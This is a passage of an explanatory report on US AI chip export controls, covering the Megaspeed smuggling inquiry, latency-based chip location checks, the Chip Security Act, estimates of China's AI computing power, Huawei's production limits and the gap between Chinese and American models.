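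The inquiry also came to involve Nvidia's leadership. Jensen Huang resigned in November over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, a day after Trump publicly called for it. Colette Kress had been interim chief executive for less than two weeks. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that the government knew of nothing to suggest Jensen Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump also urged Nvidia to continue its internal review of export compliance.

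The president's role matters more for policy than the resignation does. Trump's administration licenses Nvidia's sales, collects a charge on some of them and is investigating one of Nvidia's former customers. When the president vouches for Nvidia's chief executive during that investigation, other companies may reasonably wonder how evenly the government will apply the rules.

Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in early December that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". He also said that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, but prosecutors alleged such diversion within a week. The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed*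 reports that Nvidia has delayed its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator while it examines possible export violations.

### Checking a chip's location

Huang's point about distant customers is the main argument for using the chips themselves to help with enforcement. A manufacturer loses track of a chip after the first or second sale, but it could still query the chip to verify its approximate location.

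The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

> Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

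Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for a distance of up to 100 kilometres. A cautious inspector would assume 150 kilometres, because radio and some newer cables carry signals faster than ordinary fibre. The next table shows the shortest possible delays for a landmark in Singapore, using approximate straight-line distances.

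| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore (km) | Shortest delay by ordinary fibre (ms) | Shortest delay by any means (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | 50 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hainan, the nearest part of China | 2,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 | 26 | 17 |
| Beijing | 4,500 | 45 | 30 |

A chip that responds within 5 milliseconds must be less than 750 kilometres away and therefore cannot be in China. Real networks are slower than the theoretical minimum because cables take detours and equipment adds delays, but a chip in Johor should still pass easily. A smuggler can delay a chip's response but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass as one in Johor while its key stays secret. Network congestion may, however, prevent a legitimate chip's location from being verified.

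The method works less well near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local landmark in less than a millisecond to show that it is not in China. A slow response also proves little on its own, since a delay of 40 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in Shenzhen or that the network in Johor is busy. Using more landmarks narrows down the chip's possible locations, because it must lie within the maximum distance from each one.

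The check works only if the chip's key stays secret. A thief who extracted the key could install it in a cheap computer near the landmark, and that computer would answer while the real chip ran in Beijing. Extraction is difficult, and if every chip has its own key, it would have to be repeated for each one. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed such a check because they would have had no valid key.

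Location checks cannot establish who is using a chip, so a Malaysian data centre that rents its servers to a company in Beijing would pass every time. They also cannot reach a chip that is switched off or disconnected, but if a thousand servers stopped responding soon after delivery, BIS would have a good reason to visit. The greatest benefit of the checks may be helping BIS decide which warehouse to visit, because it has one officer responsible for most of a region.

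### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that customers can use to monitor their chips. It can estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, a feature the company offered first for Blackwell chips. Nvidia said the software only reads information and cannot switch a chip off. Because installation is voluntary, the software is useful to data-centre owners who want to show they are following the rules, but smugglers can choose not to install it.

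The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers from both parties introduced in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal training, quotes bill text that would let Commerce choose among several options, including periodic inspections at the buyer's premises instead of a location signal. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option.

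Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a company could move equipment before the inspectors came. This is a serious weakness if Commerce chooses inspections alone, given the allegations about dummy servers. Requiring companies to attest to their chips' location would be weaker still, since smugglers already lie on such forms.

The chip industry's main objection to the bill is that it is unworkable. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Foster's account is second-hand, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But Nvidia's own software already uses the basic method,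 so the objection is less convincing for new chips than for older ones that lack the necessary hardware.

The security objection is stronger, because any extra software that communicates with the outside gives attackers something to exploit. A hostile government would also learn from a badly protected list of locations where its rivals keep their best computers. Some banks, laboratories and armed forces deliberately keep their systems off the internet, so their chips could not reply to a landmark and would need inspections instead. A check that returns only a signed reply would reveal much less about customers than general monitoring software, which can record how heavily they use each chip.

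Chinese buyers have further reasons to be suspicious. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or kill switches. A location check doesn't require a kill switch, but foreign customers have to trust that the chip doesn't have one, particularly if the manufacturer can later change its software. Compulsory tracking may therefore push lawful buyers towards Huawei. Nvidia would lose few sales this way in China, where Beijing already restricts imports of its chips, but it could lose more in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where governments have more freedom to choose.

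The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8, and Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it includes the act. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill. Even once enacted, the act would have little effect on chips already abroad until their owners installed new software or replaced them.

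### Whether enforcement is the weak part

The Megaspeed case supports the view that enforcement is the weakest part of the controls. Prosecutors allege that servers continued to flow after Commerce had opened an inquiry, after the server maker had stopped the account, and possibly after Nvidia had done the same. The first public charge naming the company came in December 2026, and the man who allegedly financed the purchases is out of prosecutors' reach. AI chips lose much of their value in a few years, so a smuggler who evades investigators for two years has delivered most of what the customer wanted.

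The growing number of prosecutions could reflect better detection, more smuggling or both, since only the schemes that investigators find reach the courts. Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips vary widely. The guilty pleas in Texas and New York suggest that prosecutors can build strong cases once they have documents and a cooperating witness. Most of the alleged schemes needed at least one person inside the United States, and people there now run a real risk of prosecution.

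But Chinese companies obtained much of their computing power from American chips legally, so more inspectors would not have prevented it. They bought A800s and H800s while these were legal and rented servers in Malaysia under the 2009 opinion. Shao chairs the listed company Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, according to Chinese corporate records. In early October 2023, before the United States restricted the H800, Lettall disclosed that a subsidiary had received servers with that chip. Prosecutors do not name or accuse Lettall, and Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, could not establish whether the company had any part in the alleged scheme.

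The November 2026 rule closes some of those lawful routes and gives BIS more to police. BIS will have to find out who owns the tenants of foreign data centres, how much computing power each tenant uses and whether several sites count as one. None of these facts can be determined from a chip's location signal, and a dishonest operator can change them without moving any chips.

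## Where China's computing power comes from

Chinese organisations have bought some of their AI chips legally and got others from smugglers. They also rent many chips abroad and increasingly buy chips made in China. No government publishes a breakdown, so estimates come from outside researchers using company accounts, court documents, trade statistics and press reports.

These researchers add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak speed on dense 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, an H20 as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.5. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is close to its TPP divided by 15,824 and, like TPP, doesn't account for memory, links between chips or software.

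### Chips bought legally

The most complete count by source is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from April 2026 in a newsletter on Chinese technology. For legal purchases it relies on Epoch AI's sales data:

| Chip | When China could buy it without a licence | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | November 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
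| H800 | 2023, until October | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD's MI250X and MI308 | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The total is about 463,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is the most certain of the estimates, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales and made most of these chips only for China. The main uncertainty is how many A100s went to China, since Nvidia sold them worldwide. The AMD figure looks too high because it is based on each MI308 having two-thirds of an H100's speed, which would have put the chip far above the export threshold, but the error is too small to matter.

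The choice of unit matters much more for the H20. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which match only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. Counting them in H100-equivalents of arithmetic therefore understates how many users China can serve with its existing models.

Licensed sales have added little since. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November 2026. Each H200 counts as one H100 because the two chips have the same processor.

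### Smuggled chips

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an estimate of chip smuggling into China that later estimates build on. To produce it, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist multiplied the number of sellers in China's unofficial market by the number of chips each might handle in a year. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

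Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 and checks it by a second method. Smuggled chips must be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold to buyers in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both points. For sales, it followed CNAS, assuming 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. For diversion, it listed every case alleged in indictments and press investigations, and discounted the total for false allegations and chips that never arrived. It then scaled the total up to include undetected schemes, assuming that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of the trade. This second method gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

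Combining the two methods, Epoch AI puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is encouraging that the methods agree, but both depend heavily on guesses. The list of alleged diversions adds up to 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of it. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips. If that is right, the list's total falls by more than a third.

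ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period is lower, at 452,000, with a range of 193,500 to 1.3 million. It counts all of CNAS's 140,000 chips as H100s, although CNAS assumed that about a third were slower A100s. For 2025 it adds 312,000 from a simulation. The simulation's result was 240,000 until a single court case, the Super Micro charges, became public and raised it by 30 percent.

SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure. Patel and colleagues (2026) write in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20. The figure comes from a commercial model that tracks the production and destination of AI chips, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

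Converting gigawatts to chips requires knowing which power they measure. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, but a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI's database. The possible readings differ by more than a factor of three:

| What the 1.5 gigawatts measures | If all the chips are H100s | If all are B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Whole data centres | 1.1 million chips, 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 750,000 chips, 1.9 million H100-equivalents |
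| The chips alone | 2.1 million chips, 2.1 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million chips, 3.8 million H100-equivalents |

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure to "up to 1.5 million" chips, the highest estimate for B200s.

The CNAS and SemiAnalysis figures are closer than they look, because CNAS counted one year and SemiAnalysis counted everything up to November 2026, by which time smugglers were moving faster chips. Trade statistics help to test the difference. China records imports by where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan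 reports exporting to China.

Legal trade in ordinary servers would also produce a gap, so the price is better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what an AI server costs. They estimate the total value at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, that would be 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 brings the total to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which fits the whole-data-centre reading of SemiAnalysis's figure but is hard to reconcile with the higher reading.

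*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found a similar mismatch for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Malaysia is only one route. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and corporate records, also traced restricted chips to purchases by universities.

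### Capacity rented abroad

Rented computing power is probably the largest source, and the least is known about it. ChinaTalk estimates it at 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The article starts with known projects, mainly a cluster that Oracle is building for ByteDance in Johor, along with others for Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It assigns each a range of possible sizes, then adds an allowance for unreported projects.

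*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets far wider bounds on this rented compute, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and they don't disclose how much of that compute serves Chinese customers. The upper bound comes from subtracting what American AI developers rent, so it is closer to the maximum possible than to a likely figure. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers for their share of Chinese business and got no answer.

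Delays in sending data over long distances do not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using these overseas chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects they do. During training, the chips exchange results with one another inside the data centre, and developers in Beijing only need to send the data once. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

These estimates predate the November 2026 rule on remote access. If operators in Southeast Asia keep cancelling Chinese contracts, the part of China's computing power that is rented abroad will fall.

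### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have designed and sold chips equivalent to 904,000 H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Alibaba's chip division follows with 70,500 H100-equivalents, then the specialist designer Cambricon with 44,000. Seven smaller suppliers make up the rest.

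The unit counts come mostly from company reports and are fairly reliable. Converting them to H100 equivalents is less reliable, because few outsiders have tested whether the chips reach their advertised speed.

### Adding up the sources

The four estimates give the following sum, in H100-equivalents. It describes roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | Median | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 463,000 | 395,000 | 570,000 |
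| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 | 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1,748,500 | 4,815,000 |

ChinaTalk reports the total as 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Those limits match the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. Adding the limits this way exaggerates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be too high at once. A common approximation is to square each median's distance from its limit, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a narrower range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

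However, the errors are not fully independent. A chip missing from a Malaysian data centre is either in China or still in the region, where a Chinese company may be renting it. A researcher who is unsure which could count it in both rows. Using Epoch AI's figure for smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's raises the total to about 3.1 million.

Two checks support the order of magnitude. A second ChinaTalk article estimates the computing power China needs to train and run its models, and also arrives at about 2.8 million. Its author calls this method less precise, but the two writers compared numbers only after they had finished. A reader of the first article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals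 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million in the table for chips inside China.

By this count, smuggled and rented chips make up 52 percent of China's computing power. Grunewald's own estimate is "almost half".

### Chip-making equipment

The domestic share can grow only as fast as Chinese factories can increase production, and the first limit is their equipment. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a silicon disc called a wafer. TSMC prints its finest patterns with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government has never licensed for China. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, uses older machines whose light has a wavelength fourteen times as long. To print finer lines than these machines can in one exposure, SMIC divides the pattern among several masks and exposes the wafer several times. Each exposure takes machine time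 and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before.

The October 2022 rule required licences for chip-making equipment going to Chinese plants that make logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or advanced memory. It also restricted Americans from helping to run such plants. Japan and the Netherlands added controls on some of their own machines in 2023, and BIS extended the US controls to 24 more types of equipment in December 2024. SMIC still has the machines it bought before the controls took effect.

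In a study of Huawei's production, Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. It expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold lead in density until 2030, because China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before then.

Wafer supply is a smaller problem. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend dies.

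### Yields and the dies from TSMC

Some of the dies on every wafer have defects. Because defects fall more or less at random, a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. In the simplest model, the share of working dies is

> Yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

SMIC does not publish its defect rate. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of dies measuring 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's 910C, would work, compared with 45 percent of dies measuring 400 square millimetres. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres in place of the 910C's two larger ones. This gives Huawei more working silicon from each wafer but puts less silicon in each chip.

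Huawei could use the larger dies earlier because TSMC had made many of them. TSMC has not been allowed to supply Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend chip and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, enough for a million 910Cs. If that figure is right, much of the computing power that the estimates count as Chinese-made came from dies made in Taiwan.

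BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which presumes that any advanced logic chip a foundry makes is a controlled AI chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left some designers with fewer ways to overcome that presumption. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chinese designers will find it harder to work with TSMC. Those that lose access to TSMC will probably turn to SMIC, where they would compete with Huawei for wafers.

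### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is currently the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM.

Huawei has adapted its products to the shortage. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, in these groups:

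| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM. Huawei's 950PR handles the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's whole input at once and depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer token by token.

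CXMT's HBM capacity could grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis forecasts that Epoch AI uses. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide would raise that percentage to 11. Even then, the main limit would only be starting to shift from the amount of memory to each chip's arithmetic speed.

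The forecast depends on Chinese memory makers meeting ambitious targets, but the comparison with Nvidia would not change much if they fell far short of those targets or far exceeded them. In a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Software

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has improved for almost twenty years. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, dates from 2018 and is harder to use. When software schedules calculations badly, the processors wait for data, so the chip runs below its rated speed. Epoch AI writes that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

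Unlike the other limits, weak software does not depend on foreign suppliers. If the controls push more Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, they will find faults for Huawei to fix, much as Nvidia's customers have found faults in CUDA. Epoch AI considers this a realistic route to competitive software but sees only the beginnings of it so far, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

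### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

The next table compares Huawei's best current chip with the H100 and the B300, using the companies' published speeds in trillions of operations per second.

| | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipments | Late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| 8-bit speed | 1,000 | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| 4-bit speed | 2,000 | Not supported | 13,500 |
| Memory (GB) | 144 | 80 | 288 |
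| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 8,000 |

Huawei's 950DT comes four years after Nvidia's H100 and has half its arithmetic speed, though its memory is larger and somewhat faster. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000, half that of Nvidia's B300. If that is right, the 950DT and B300 provide about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

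Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips on one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips. At that size, it can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

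Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, which widens the gap in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips, and expects 1.5 million against 5.9 million in 2026. Huawei's 2026 total would be about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4 percent by computing power (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million).

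Chinese suppliers have gained market share in China. Tom's Hardware reports that they had 41 percent of the country's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia had 55 percent, down from a claimed peak of 95 percent in 2022.

### Shares of the world's computing power

Published figures for China's share of world AI computing power range from about 5 to 15 percent, mainly because researchers count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure, just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. It counts only chips from Huawei and the leading foreign suppliers that Chinese companies bought openly. Dividing the estimates above by the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents shows how the share grows as the count becomes broader:

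| What counts as Chinese | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Also other Chinese suppliers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Also smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | 2.03 million | 10% |
| Also capacity rented abroad | 3.05 million | 15% |

The American share is easier to measure and much larger. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. These shares measure ownership, so they include chips that the companies rent to foreign customers, including Chinese ones.

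The gap was still widening in 2026. In October, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where new chips went, a method that relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan. According to the Taiwanese news site Yam News, Epoch AI found that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips were slower models.

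American policy could change this trend quickly. Before the H200 decision, the think tank IFP projected that in 2026 the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China if it allowed no exports and nobody smuggled chips. The ratio would fall below four if it allowed sales of the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia had proposed for China. The government did not approve the B30A, but it approved nearly 880,000 other chips. If almost all of them were H200s, they would have added as much computing power as Huawei's total production for 2026.

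## What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Judging the controls means asking whether China has less compute than it would have bought without them, whether the shortage has held back its models, and whether any delay has served the military and strategic aims behind the rules. The evidence is weaker for each successive question.

### The effect on compute

At the end of 2025, Chinese organisations had roughly 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, counting smuggled and rented chips. The controls only partly explain this share, because Chinese companies also spend less. Phenomenal World put China's expected AI spending for 2025 at $98 billion, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were spending $320 billion. The gap in private investment is larger, at $12.4 billion in China against $285.9 billion in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds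 China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

The computing power Chinese companies got for their money is better evidence. They paid almost $18 billion for H20s with the combined arithmetic speed of 224,000 H100s. At an assumed $30,000 each, the same money would have bought about 600,000 H100s, with nearly three times the computing power. Nvidia might not have been able to supply that many, but the controls clearly made compute scarcer and more expensive in China. The size of the effect is uncertain because smuggling and foreign rentals replaced some of what companies could not import, and Beijing has kept out many of the H200s that Washington approved.

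### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese one. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index of capability. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

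The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, uses a similar method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and looks for the values of capability and difficulty that best fit all the results:

> Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

CAISI (2026) applied this to V4 Pro, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026, and found it about eight months behind. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

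On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, which are harder for developers to train for. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems (97 percent against 100), but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which has an interest in the result, but Epoch AI's independent index gives a similar result.

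The next Chinese models came closer to matching American ones. In June, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In July, another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of web programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

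How far K3 trailed the best American models depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, estimates a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which heavily weights short programming tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months using a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index. K3 also lost ground quickly as American companies released new models. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by September.

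News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. These figures can mislead because test scores can't exceed 100 percent. Once both countries' models get nearly everything right, the gap in scores shrinks even if the American model is much better at harder tasks.

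The lag in months also has a weakness because it is backward-looking. A government trying to stay ahead cares more about how long China will need to match today's best American model. Scaling01 extended the trend lines and estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, around March 2027. That would be 11 months after the announcement, about twice K3's backward-looking lag.

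Most 2026 measurements of the gap fall between four and eight months, so it is no wider than its average since 2023, even though the United States has been adding compute much faster than China. However, each month of lead may now mean a larger difference in capability than it used to. According to scaling01, the length of programming task that the best models can handle doubles about every four months, so a model with an eight-month lead can handle tasks four times as long.

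### How Chinese developers stayed close

Chinese developers have kept up while using much less compute for each model. Epoch AI estimates the number of arithmetic operations that went into training many of the models on its index:

| Model | Country | Version released | Training operations (trillion trillion) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | March 2025 | 3.4 | 137 |
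| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

Epoch AI calls its estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, but the differences are too large for moderate errors to matter. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute and a fifth of GPT-4's, yet it scored five points below GPT-5, a gap smaller than the eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

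Better methods explain part of this. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token, which saves most of the arithmetic. Chinese developers also publish much of their work, so more efficient methods soon spread from one company to the others. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, credits this openness with keeping Chinese developers near the frontier despite their shortage of compute.

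Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to improve an Alibaba model. A developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it repeatedly in training. American computing power produced the answers, so a count of Chinese chips does not include it.

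Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). If the official is right, the chip controls have worked better than the model gap suggests, but American companies' own products have offset much of the benefit.

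### DeepSeek

Both sides of the debate over the controls cite DeepSeek more than any other case. The company reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which took about 57 days. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step before answering. After the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a fast American chip that China could buy legally until October 2023. V3 therefore shows that the first version of the controls left a large gap, and that a skilled team could do a lot with a modest cluster. It provides little evidence of what a developer could do without Nvidia. Phenomenal World called DeepSeek a "catch-22" for the controls, which had failed whether DeepSeek succeeded without American chips or obtained them illegally, but this overlooks the chips it could buy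 legally. A House committee has also concluded that DeepSeek bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

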